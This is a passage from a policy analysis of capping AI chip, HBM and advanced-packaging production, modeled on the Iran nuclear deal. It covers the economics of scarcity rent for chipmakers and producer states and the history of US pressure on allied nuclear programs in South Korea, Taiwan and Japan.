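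The simplest cap on HBM would count stacks, but stacks are getting taller. Amazon's Trainium3 and a coming Google chip use stacks of twelve dies where their predecessors used eight, according to Chiam and colleagues. A limit in gigabytes would be harder to get around. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB, against 141 GB on the earlier H200, according to Epoch AI, so a fixed number of gigabytes would supply only about half as many of the newer chips. Manufacturers could still make the memory faster, and Nvidia and others are already pressing them to do so. Chip designers could also do without HBM. The American company Groq has sold chips that run trained models and keep their data in memory on the processor die.

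Buyers would have time to stockpile before a limit took effect. In December 2024, as Washington prepared to restrict HBM sales to China, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that buyers other than the four American designers received about 38% of that quarter's HBM supply, a jump it describes as consistent with reports of Chinese stockpiling.

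The effect of an HBM cut on ordinary memory depends on how many wafers each kind needs per bit. HBM takes about three times as many as DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). S&P Global (2026) noted that by June 2026 Micron put the figure at more than three. Chiam and colleagues expected it to approach four with HBM4, the newest generation.

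Calculating HBM's share of DRAM wafers also requires its share of DRAM bits. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free about 27,690 million gigabits of memory, equal to about 7% of 2026 DRAM demand and nearly 80% of HBM demand. Those figures imply about 35,000 million gigabits of HBM out of 396,000 million gigabits of DRAM, or 9%. If HBM makes up a share h of all bits and needs r times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, its share of wafers is rh / (rh + 1 − h). With h at 0.09 and r at 3, that share is 0.27 / 1.18, or 23%.

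Now suppose a cap halves HBM output. Half of HBM's wafers go back to ordinary memory:

| For every 1,000 DRAM wafers | HBM needs 3 times the wafers per bit | HBM needs 4 times the wafers per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers making HBM before the cap | 229 | 283 |
| Wafers making ordinary memory before the cap | 771 | 717 |
| Wafers that return to ordinary memory | 114 | 142 |
| Rise in ordinary memory output | 15% | 20% |

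At three gigabits of ordinary memory for each gigabit of HBM, the world would give up about 17,500 million gigabits of HBM and gain about 52,500 million gigabits of ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues estimated that halving sales of phones, PCs and similar consumer devices would free 55,390 million gigabits. In a year of memory shortage, the cap would therefore bring nearly as much relief.

The example generously assumes that manufacturers convert every wafer without losing any time. They would probably want to convert, because Chiam and colleagues found that ordinary memory had become about as profitable as HBM under existing contracts, or more so. But contracts could slow the change. By December 2025, Micron had already agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026.

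### Advanced packaging

TSMC's packaging lines, which mount the parts of an AI chip on a slice of silicon called an interposer, serve mostly AI, though less exclusively than HBM does. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers took at least four-fifths of this capacity in 2025, but the lines may soon serve a wider market. AMD could need around 530,000 packaging wafers in 2027, up from about 130,000 in 2026, with part of the increase going to its next server CPU, according to estimates in Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027*.

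Counting finished packages would be simple, but the count would not reflect their size, which is growing even faster than that of dies. Makers measure packages in reticles, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, a little under nine square centimeters. TSMC now produces five-reticle packages in volume and is developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of the company's October call. A fourteen-reticle package has nearly three times the area of a five-reticle one but would still count as one package.

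Counting interposer wafers would fix that for a while. But TSMC is developing CoPoS, which replaces round wafers with rectangular panels, and a limit written in wafers might not cover panels. Intel's alternative, EMIB, connects dies through small silicon bridges and needs no full interposer. Amazon and Google are already adopting it to different degrees, according to Chiam and colleagues. Nvidia has also sent work to other companies, including the American firm Amkor, which it had package H200s for China. A packaging limit would have to cover any package that combines a processor with HBM, however it is made.

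Such a limit would also need a rule on stockpiles, as the Iran deal did. If fabs kept making processor dies and HBM that nobody was allowed to package, the parts would pile up. Packaging begins about halfway through the sixteen weeks between fab and finished chip, so a state with a store of both could save roughly half that time, much as a store of reactor-grade uranium would shorten the route to a bomb. At the end of September 2025, Nvidia already held unfinished Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, that had used processor wafers but not yet any packaging or HBM.

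### Would other products suffer?

MIRI expects its controls to have little effect on other chips. It explains on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, that AI chips share some manufacturing processes with phone chips, but inspectors could easily recognize an AI chip by its large amount of HBM and its specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise expected an agreement to classify certain chips as AI chips and exclude the rest, as American export controls do.

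Large data center chips are easy to recognize. Chips near the boundary are harder to classify, such as Groq's chips or the RTX 4090, which has matrix circuits and exceeded the American limit without any HBM. According to MIRI's notes, most AI chips come from 5 nm lines in perhaps two or three plants. The main chip families are moving to 3 nm, so inspectors would already need to watch a different set of plants.

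MIRI's claim was about monitoring production, whereas a cap would reduce it. The effect would depend on what governments capped. If they capped a fab's output of processor wafers, phone and PC makers would lose supply, because they still use a large share of the most advanced wafers. If they capped only AI chips, other buyers would gain, because the fab would have spare wafers for them. A cap on HBM would benefit phone and PC makers in the same way, as the worked example suggests. A cap on packaging would free very little capacity for them, because an interposer line cannot make phone processors, and for now it would harm few buyers outside AI.

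But the cap in MIRI's draft treaty is meant to guard against breakout, and a cap that still allows phone chips leaves the most advanced fabs able to return to AI chips within months. Iran's surplus centrifuges had no other product to make, so Iran lost only enrichment capacity when it stored them. A fab owner who had to store 3 nm tools would also lose phone, PC and car business. A cap on processors can therefore hardly spare other industries and also slow a breakout.

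HBM stacking and advanced packaging partly escape this trade-off, since governments could shut those lines down without affecting ordinary chips. But packaging lines are quicker to build than wafer fabs. TSMC's packaging capacity grew about fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025, whereas Chiam and colleagues expected the company to fall short of demand for 3 nm wafers for two more years because it first had to build the factory space. Limiting packaging would therefore delay a determined state less than limiting wafers would.

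### Is there a counterpart to enriched uranium?

Critics of the nuclear comparison doubt that AI has an equivalent of fissile material. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that nuclear controls work as an export cartel, and that a cartel must supply something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Enriched uranium and plutonium qualify. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, according to the commentary, but smugglers have taken advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies may in time match the leading manufacturers, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware.

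A common objection in the literature to comparing AI with nuclear technology is that AI is a general-purpose technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which treated the chip supply chain as the counterpart to fissile material. Hatz thought the comparison could be useful even where it fails, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

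Smuggling is a weaker objection to a production cap than to export controls, because a cap would leave smugglers with fewer chips to move. The argument that the leading manufacturers' advantage is temporary is sound, but that advantage could last a decade. Wei said that developing a process like A14, building the capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years.

Processor wafers fit the critics' case best, since a wafer can become almost any kind of advanced chip. HBM comes closest to enriched uranium because AI uses nearly all HBM, three companies supply almost the whole market, and the leading designs depend on it. But engineers can design an AI chip without HBM if they accept less memory capacity, whereas a nuclear bomb requires fissile material. Packaging falls somewhere in between because AI takes most of the capacity but designers can choose among several methods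 and suppliers.

The critics' argument about algorithms is the most serious because it applies at all three places. Scher and colleagues cite historical trends in which the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years, chips made under an unchanged cap could do training that once would have taken 27 times as many. They would therefore also prohibit much of the research that improves AI algorithms. For uranium, the IAEA has used the same measure, 25 kg, since the 1970s. The JCPOA also restricted Iran's research on centrifuges, but no research in Iran was going to cut the uranium needed for a bomb by two-thirds each year.

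## What a cap would cost and who would pay

Russia built Iran's only working power reactor, at Bushehr, and supplies its fuel. A reactor of that size, about 1,000 megawatts, uses roughly 100,000 SWU of enrichment a year. The JCPOA let Iran keep running 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz, with a capacity of about 4,500 SWU a year, so enriching one year's fuel would have taken them some 22 years. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said in July 2014 that the country would eventually need 190,000 SWU a year, about forty times the capped plant's capacity.

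The capped plant's output was worth very little on the world market. At 2015 prices of roughly $60 to $90 per SWU, a year's output would have sold for $270,000 to $400,000. Before the deal Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, only about half of them running. All of them together could have done perhaps 20,000 SWU a year, worth less than $2 million.

The nuclear program had cost Iran far more than that. Vaez and Sadjadpour (2013), in *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey*, estimated the cost at "well over $100 billion" in lost foreign investment and oil revenue. By then, sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports to less than half their 2011 level, according to Ynetnews. Later estimates were higher: a former Iranian foreign minister said $450 billion, according to Marketplace's *What Might Happen After Iran Sanctions Are Lifted* (2014), and Sadjadpour said in June 2015 that the total might be as much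 as $500 billion, according to Business Insider's *Iran's nuclear program has been an astronomical waste for the country* (2015). These totals are rough and probably include some losses that other US disputes with Iran would have caused anyway. The program could supply at best 2% of Iran's energy, Sadjadpour said in the Marketplace article.

The JCPOA therefore let Iran recover money it was already losing, in exchange for limits on plants that earned almost nothing. Iran's real sacrifices were prestige, bargaining power and a shorter route to a bomb, which had no market price but still mattered a good deal. Torbati reported in *Iran's Nuclear Programme Entails Huge Costs, Few Benefits* that Vaez and Sadjadpour thought Iran had too much pride and too many sunk costs in the program to abandon it.

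### What the chipmakers earn

A cap would apply to chip companies that are now making record profits. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives TSMC's third-quarter revenue, and *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) gives its operating margin of 58.7%. The figures for SK Hynix come from *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026), those for Samsung from *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (Xinhua, 2026), and those for Micron from *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026). The table converts won at about 1,330 to the dollar.

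| Company | Quarter (2026) | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | July–September | $46.7 billion | $27.4 billion | 59% |
| SK Hynix | July–September | $78.8 billion | $62.8 billion | 80% |
| Samsung, chip division only | July–September | $110.1 billion | $79.7 billion | 72% |
| Micron | June–August | $54.2 billion | $43.8 billion | 81% |

Together the four earned about $214 billion in three months, roughly twice what Vaez and Sadjadpour thought Iran's program had cost over decades.

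It is harder to say how much of this comes from AI. High-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue, up from 66% a quarter earlier, according to 郑, though not all of that is AI. Micron's two data center units brought in 63% of its revenue. For the Korean companies, AI's contribution goes well beyond HBM, because AI servers also use a lot of ordinary memory and flash storage, and every wafer that goes to HBM makes ordinary memory scarcer and more expensive.

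### The weight of chips in each economy

Chips made up about a third of Taiwan's exports in 2025. Servers and other computing equipment, much of it built around AI chips, made up an even larger share. TSMC's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was about NT$880 billion, roughly an eighth of Taiwan's average quarterly GDP in 2025.

South Korea's dependence has grown even faster. Chips were about 24% of its exports in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix sold about $184 billion of memory, slightly more than the country's average quarterly exports of all goods in 2025, though the companies make some of that memory in China. Their combined chip profit of 190 trillion won equaled more than a quarter of average quarterly GDP in 2025. The government has a direct stake in this profit. At South Korea's top corporate rate, about 27.5% with local tax, the tax on it would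 be around 50 trillion won before credits and deductions. The national budget for all of 2026 is 728 trillion won. Employees have a stake too, since SK Hynix agreed in 2025 to pay its workers a tenth of its operating profit.

Japan's chip industry earns its money further up the supply chain, supplying about 30% of the world's chipmaking equipment and about half its chip materials. Tokyo Electron makes machines that coat and etch wafers, Disco makes machines that grind them thin enough to stack, and Advantest makes testers for AI chips and HBM. Shin-Etsu and Sumco together produce about half the world's silicon wafers.

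American companies take more than half of global chip revenue, mainly from design, design software and manufacturing equipment, according to *Invested Allies* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Nvidia alone had revenue of about $216 billion in the year to January 2026. Factories are a smaller but growing part of the American stake, and federal subsidies have paid for some of them.

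### Why a cap might not cut producers' income

A cap that cut the whole industry's unit sales by 30% would also raise prices, so revenue would not fall by the same 30%. The size of the price increase depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1%. If e is constant, the price at which buyers will take a quantity Q is proportional to Q^(−1/e). Revenue is price times quantity, so it is proportional to Q^(1−1/e).

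Suppose a cap cuts output to 70% of its present level. If the elasticity e is 0.5, the price rises by a factor of 0.7^(−2), or about 2.04, so producers' revenue rises by about 43% even though they sell fewer chips. If e is 2, the price rises by about 20% and revenue falls by about 16%. If e is 1, as when buyers have a fixed budget in dollars, revenue does not change.

TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, so production costs were about 34% of revenue. The last two columns of the table show the change in gross profit based on that figure, first if costs fall in proportion to output and then if they do not fall at all.

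| Elasticity | Price | Revenue | Gross profit, costs fall with output | Gross profit, costs stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +104% | +43% | +80% | +65% |
| 1 | +43% | no change | +15% | no change |
| 2 | +20% | −16% | −9% | −25% |

Much of a fab's cost is depreciation on machines the owner has already bought, so the last column is probably more accurate for TSMC in the first few years. Even so, a cap that cut output by 30% could leave the industry richer if buyers gave up chips only after large price rises.

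Economists call this extra profit scarcity rent. The companies do not cut output themselves because agreeing to do so would break antitrust law, and none has much reason to do it alone, since its rivals would take the sales. A government cap would impose the restraint on all of them at once and make it legal. Makers of ozone-depleting chemicals earned such rents under the ozone treaty.

The published literature contains no good estimate of e for AI chips. In the short run, an AI company has few substitutes for an Nvidia chip and fears falling behind its competitors, which suggests a low value. Over several years, buyers can write more efficient software, keep old chips longer or turn to Chinese suppliers, so demand becomes more elastic. The price of computing has also fallen for decades while total spending on it has grown, which is consistent with an elasticity above 1, although new uses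 for computers would have raised spending too. A cap could plausibly give producers a windfall in the first year or two that shrinks as buyers adjust.

The model also assumes that a cap does not change demand, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would reduce demand for chips by limiting training. If those limits cut the number of chips that buyers want at any given price by 30%, a cap at 70% of today's output would not raise prices, and producers would lose 30% of their revenue. A cap is therefore most profitable for chipmakers when it is the only restriction on AI, but Scher and colleagues want it as a supplement to several others.

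### Who would collect the scarcity rent

If buyers do pay more, the money goes to whoever controls the scarce item, which may not be the company that runs the fab. TSMC and the memory makers have both been short of capacity this year, but the memory makers' revenue has grown much faster. SK Hynix's revenue rose 328% from a year earlier, according to Nam, and Samsung's memory revenue rose 427%, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*. TSMC's rose 41% in dollars, although Wei, its chief executive, said the gap between supply and demand was still large and customers kept raising their orders.

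Memory is closer to a commodity, and its contract prices follow the market within months. TSMC negotiates with its customers over years and has raised prices much more cautiously. Nvidia and other designers capture part of the value of TSMC's scarce capacity by charging what buyers will pay for the finished chips.

The design of a cap could change that. Production quotas for fabs would give TSMC more power over prices, while quotas of finished chips for designers would let Nvidia collect more of the rent. Governments could also auction the permits and keep the money themselves, in which case companies would lose volume without gaining the higher income. Under the national quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed, much of the rent would probably arise in Taiwan and South Korea, while the buyers are mostly American.

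### What the 2026 memory shortage suggests

The memory market offers the closest thing to an experiment in limiting chip supply. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 13 to 18% in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to TrendForce figures in 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 영업익 100조 '新기록'…글로벌 테크기업 새 역사 썼다*, because HBM was taking up production capacity while demand for server memory grew. Micron's revenue for the year to August was 3.6 times the previous year's. Memory makers usually increase output by about a fifth a year, so most of that increase in revenue must have come from higher prices.

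The most useful evidence comes from Micron's business with phone and PC makers. It was the only Micron unit that shipped less memory in the quarter to August, yet it had the highest operating margin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. That margin rose from 29% to 88% in a year, and the unit's revenue rose from about $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion. Phone and PC sales were not booming, so buyers seem to have received less memory and paid far more for it, as they would under a cap with a low elasticity.

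The rise in revenue across the industry is still not a clean test of elasticity, because it happened mainly because data center owners wanted far more memory than before at every price. In the model, that raises the constant in front of Q^(−1/e), so a company whose price triples while output grows slightly could be facing almost any elasticity. Phone and PC makers were also bidding against data center owners for the same wafers, and some were probably buying early because they expected prices to keep rising. A cap would restrict supply without creating a boom in demand, and it might well end the current one.

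Contracts would also delay any windfall. SK Hynix has long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Nam, and Micron has already sold most of the HBM it will make in 2027. Where a contract fixes the price, a seller that delivers less earns less, and it may have to argue with the customer over whether a government order excuses the shortfall.

### Who would lose even if producers gained

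Buyers would lose in every version of the model. With e at 0.5, they would pay 43% more in total for 30% fewer chips. For AI chips, the losses would fall mostly on American cloud companies and AI developers, and then on their customers.

The memory shortage has already hurt some divisions of the companies that profit from it. Samsung's division for phones, televisions and appliances lost 0.8 trillion won in the third quarter, while its chip division earned 106.5 trillion. Higher memory prices had raised the consumer division's costs, according to 권. A cap on AI chips alone might not raise costs for phone buyers, since fabs could switch to other products, but it would raise them for anyone who rents computing power.

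Makers of chipmaking equipment would lose sales without any rise in price to compensate, because they sell mainly to customers who are expanding. If an industry adds 20% to its capacity each year and replaces another 5%, a freeze on capacity would cut its equipment orders by 80%, even with fabs still running at full output. Actual losses would be smaller if fabs kept upgrading to newer processes, and equipment makers also earn money from servicing machines already in use. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, according to 郑, and expects its spending from 2026 to 2028 to be well above that of the previous three years. Much of that money goes to a handful of suppliers, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. The Netherlands is not among the four producer states, but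 it could lose as much as some of them.

A cap would also take effect while many fabs were half built. TSMC has nearly 20 under construction, and it plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six elsewhere. In Arizona, only one of the six fabs it planned was operating by May 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Completed fabs could sell their permitted output at a higher price, but an unfinished fab that had already cost its owner billions of dollars would have no output to sell unless the quota plan reserved a share for new plants, taken from existing ones. Companies could use some of the new space for other kinds of chips, but they are building at this pace because of AI.

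Lost growth would be the largest loss and the easiest to overlook, because a cap at today's output would do little visible harm to this year's accounts. CNAS cites a projection that South Korea's chipmaking capacity will grow by 129% over six years. If a cap froze capacity, the country would end that period with 44% of the capacity it had expected. With e at 2, its revenue would then be about a third lower than without the cap. With e at 0.5, the formula more than doubles revenue, but only because the price rises more than fivefold. Buyers probably wouldn't pay that for long, so the model is less reliable for a freeze lasting years than for a 30% cut. The projection covers all kinds of chips, so a freeze on AI chips alone would do less damage. Shareholders have already paid for much of the expected growth, and they would take their losses on the day governments announced the cap.

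### How the burden differs among the producer states

Japan would probably fare worst. Its equipment makers would lose orders, and few of its companies make the products whose prices would rise. Its materials suppliers would be safer if fabs switched to other chips and used as many wafers as before. Japan is also spending more than a trillion yen of public money on Rapidus, a new entrant that is building a 2 nm fab in Hokkaido and aims to start mass production in 2027. A cap based on past output would give Rapidus no quota.

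In South Korea, the result would depend largely on ordinary memory. Suppose, for illustration, that Samsung and SK Hynix together earn $16 billion a quarter from HBM, that a cap halves their HBM output, and that e is 0.5 for every kind of memory. Their HBM revenue would double, adding $16 billion a quarter. But the freed wafers would raise ordinary DRAM output by about 15%, which would cut its price by 24% and its revenue by 13%. With HBM at $16 billion, the two companies' other memory products brought in about $168 billion in the third quarter. If ordinary DRAM made up three-quarters of that, the loss on it would cancel the gain from HBM. Most of the rest is flash storage, which the freed wafers would not affect. A cap that also made fabs leave the spare wafers unused would be far better for Korean profits but far worse for people buying phones and PCs.

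Taiwan has the most fabs to lose and has so far been the least inclined to charge scarcity prices. Taiwanese companies have committed $250 billion to chip and AI industries in the United States under a trade agreement, and Taiwan's government has promised another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center. A cap could strand some of those investments soon after Washington had pressed for them. The "silicon shield" is the idea that American dependence on Taiwanese chips gives the United States a strong reason to protect the island. It is hard to tell whether a cap would weaken that reason, because each remaining chip would matter more, but Washington would also have agreed to accept fewer of them.

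A cap would hurt some American companies and help others. Cloud companies would pay higher prices for chips and toolmakers would lose orders, while Micron and possibly Nvidia would gain. Some of the extra money that left the country would come back, because many of the foreign shareholders in TSMC and the Korean companies are American funds. But those gains wouldn't help a cloud company that was short of chips. Congress would hear separately from the companies that lost, which include several of the largest in the country.

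## Security guarantees as pressure: how the United States restrained allied nuclear programs

Iran agreed to its limits under sanctions, which the United States has little reason to impose on Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. The United States has leverage over those three because they depend on it for defense. It keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and more than 50,000 in Japan, and it sells Taiwan most of its weapons. In the 1970s and 1980s, American officials used that dependence to stop secret nuclear weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan, but they let other allies run commercial nuclear plants far larger than any Iran has had. Comparing those outcomes helps show whether the Iran deal is hard to copy because chips are unlike uranium or because the producer states are unlike Iran.

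### South Korea's French plant

President Park Chung-hee lost confidence in American protection in 1970, when the Nixon administration decided to withdraw about 20,000 of the 63,000 US troops in South Korea, according to Burr's *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (2017). In December 1974 Park authorized work on a bomb under the code name Project 890. He also wanted a reprocessing plant to supply plutonium, and on April 12, 1975, South Korea signed a contract for one with a French company, according to Choi and Lee's *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (2024). Although the plant was small, US officials calculated that it could produce 20 kg of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs.

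The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked Seoul to cancel the contract in late summer 1975. South Korean ministers refused in September and again in October. They pointed out that South Korea had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty that spring, while Japan, which had not, was buying a much larger reprocessing plant from France without American objection. Sneider replied that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified strip between the two Koreas. He privately told Washington that Seoul resented the unequal treatment.

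In November 1975, senior State Department officials Habib and Lord proposed a harder line in *Korean Reprocessing*. They recommended warning Seoul that the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for a nuclear power reactor. South Korea could also lose other American nuclear cooperation. Canada, which was about to sell South Korea a reactor of its own, made the sale depend on Seoul cancelling its reprocessing plans, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023).

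Historians disagree about whether Washington also threatened to stop defending South Korea. Habib and Lord expressly ruled out threats to the security relationship. But Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, writes that American officials threatened to withdraw their troops, and Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, found that American officials told Park's top officials the program endangered the alliance. The warnings probably grew stronger over time. In a State Department cable of December 19, 1975, *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing*, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger asked whether South Korea would risk its "mutuality of interest" with the United States. According to Don Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas*, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his South Korean counterpart in May 1976 that Washington would review the whole relationship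 if Seoul pursued a bomb.

Officials could also present the threat as a prediction about Congress. A 1975 State Department memo published by the National Security Archive warned that the plant could weaken American domestic support for defending South Korea.

The offers were vaguer than the threats. Kissinger was willing to explore a commercial plant for making reactor fuel in South Korea, and Washington would support talks on a shared regional reprocessing plant. But he wanted Seoul to promise to cancel the French deal before he gave any details. France would accept cancellation if its company recovered its costs, about $4 million according to a July 1975 memo published by the Wilson Center. Choi and Lee argue that France wanted more in return for its cooperation, because President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was seeking American help with ballistic missiles while he delayed approval of the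 South Korean project. In their account, Seoul gave in when it realized that Giscard would not let the plant go ahead.

South Korea canceled the contract in January 1976, about five months after Sneider's first request and before construction of the plant had begun. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that their governments had delivered a "knockout blow", according to HNN's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. He was too optimistic, because Park kept Project 890 going until December 1976 and its missile work resumed nine months later.

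Hayes and Moon think Park backed down mainly because the United States had shown that it would defend South Korea. American generals had rewritten the war plan in 1975 to call for a quick offensive into the North. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border, Washington sent warships and flew daily practice runs with B-52 bombers. The weapons program Park gave up was also going badly. The CIA found that his team of about fifty warhead designers had made little progress.

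The reassurance did not last. On January 26, 1977, weeks after Park suspended the program, President Carter ordered the withdrawal of an American infantry division and the nuclear weapons based in South Korea. Hayes and Moon say some of South Korea's later nuclear and missile work was a response to that order. Carter halted most of the withdrawal in 1979.

### Taiwan's reactor

Taiwan's program took much longer to stop. It began in the 1960s, as China was developing its own bomb. In 1967 the Defense Ministry drew up a plan to make plutonium, but the physicist Wu Ta-you persuaded President Chiang Kai-shek to reject it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. Military researchers went ahead by a less direct route. They obtained a 40-megawatt research reactor from Canada, the same model India used to make plutonium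 for its 1974 explosion. Taiwan's reactor ran from 1973 to 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Taiwan built a small reprocessing laboratory. In 1976 and 1977 American officials pressed Taiwan to abandon such work, and it promised to do so. But Taiwan resisted, as declassified records in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) show. In 1978 the US embassy concluded that Taiwan was keeping its weapons option open. In the 1980s Taiwan began building a secret plant that could have separated plutonium.

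Washington learned of the plant from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a senior engineer in the program and a CIA informant, who defected in January 1988. Within days of his arrival, American officials working with the IAEA had the laboratory shut and the weapons-related facilities dismantled, according to the Taipei Times (2017). The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that by March Taiwan had stopped building the plant and closed the reactor. The IAEA had been inspecting Taiwan's declared nuclear sites throughout, under the 1971 arrangement.

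Much less is public about the American threats to Taiwan in 1988 than about those to South Korea. American officials may not have needed to spell them out. The United States had ended its defense treaty with Taiwan in 1980, so Taiwan relied on American arms sales and an unwritten expectation of help. Nuclear plants that depended on American cooperation generated more than a third of its electricity. There is no sign that Taiwan received much in return beyond keeping the support it already had. The effort to stop Taiwan's program took over a decade and succeeded only when the United States had an informant inside it.

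### Research on coercing allies

Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) explains why protecting an ally may not be enough to keep it from wanting nuclear weapons. An ally under threat has reason to worry that its protector will someday leave, and a bomb would insure against that. Gerzhoy argues that the protector can counter this motive by threatening to leave sooner if the ally builds one. The threat works only if the ally depends on the protector militarily and believes that complying will preserve its protection.

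Gerzhoy tested the argument on West Germany, using historical records of its leaders' decisions. Many scholars had thought that these leaders were content to rely on American nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy found that they kept doubting American guarantees and looking for a deterrent of their own, and that American threats to withdraw military support forced them to give up that effort. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969. This is only one case, and West Germany's dependence on the United States was about as great as it could be, since Soviet divisions were stationed just across the border.

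Nicholas Miller studied economic and political penalties in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), combining statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 with a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s, Congress made sanctions against nuclear programs far more likely. Since then, sanctions have rarely stopped a program already under way, but countries that depended heavily on the United States became much less likely to start one. Most governments that went ahead anyway were isolated and had little to lose, which makes sanctions look weaker than they are. The evidence for deterrence is indirect because nobody can observe the programs that governments decided against.

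Pakistan shows what happens without a security guarantee. Cleary describes how the Ford administration refused Islamabad one after India's 1974 test, then offered 100 attack aircraft if it would give up reprocessing. Washington had embargoed arms to Pakistan during its 1965 war with India, and Pakistan did not trust the offer. Carter cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment work. In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, he offered $400 million a year because he needed Pakistan's help there. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

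Etel Solingen gives economic integration more weight. As Choi and Lee summarize the argument, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan judged that a bomb was not worth the risk of losing access to world markets led by the United States. But a Taiwanese or South Korean government that wanted to protect its trade would resist a chip cap, because both economies now earn much of their income in those markets by selling chips.

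### Allied plants that kept running

Washington treated its allies' openly commercial plants differently. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo, which set up a joint centrifuge enterprise, Urenco. The treaty bars its members from using the enterprise to make uranium for nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear body, check the plants, and national licenses limit the enrichment level, much as the JCPOA did. But the German license for the Gronau plant allows 4.5 million SWU a year, a thousand times the capacity that the JCPOA left Iran at Natanz.

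| Plants | Approximate capacity (SWU a year) | Multiple of Iran's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz under the JCPOA | 4,500 | 1 |
| Urenco's three European plants, 2015 | 14 million | 3,100 |
| Japan's Rokkasho plant, as licensed | 1.05 million | 230 |

At 5,000 separative work units (SWU) per bomb, Urenco's European plants could in theory enrich enough uranium for about 2,800 bombs a year. Their customers' governments accept this because they trust the owners and inspectors can see what the plants make. That trust has also done harm. In the 1970s A.Q. Khan, a metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, and Iran's IR-1 centrifuge is based on one of them.

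The United States did try to restrict some allied plants. When Carter turned against reprocessing in April 1977, Japan had almost finished its reprocessing plant at Tokai, the one South Korean ministers complained about. Japan needed American consent to reprocess American-origin fuel, which gave Carter a veto over most of the plant's work. Japan protested that it had few energy resources and had acted in good faith, and the American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, urged Carter to compromise. In September the two governments agreed that Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years, while Japan put off building a plant to convert the plutonium and studied less dangerous methods. Tokai's nominal capacity was about 210 tonnes a year, so the agreement put a real limit on how much an ally's commercial plant could process. The limit was temporary, however, as Washington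 extended its permission several times and in 1988 gave Japan advance consent for thirty years.

In 2018 Japan's Atomic Energy Commission also promised to reduce the country's separated plutonium, then about 47 tonnes and mostly stored in Britain and France, and not to let it exceed that level. Japan set the ceiling itself after American officials expressed concern. This is probably the closest nuclear precedent for capping chip production at current output, although plutonium cost Japan's utilities money, while chips are profitable.

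West Germany kept more of its freedom. In 1975 it agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. According to Cleary, Kissinger told Bonn the deal would be acceptable with stronger safeguards. Carter tried to stop the sale in 1977 and failed. American troops were as important to West Germany then as they had been in the 1960s, but Washington did not threaten to withdraw them over an export contract.

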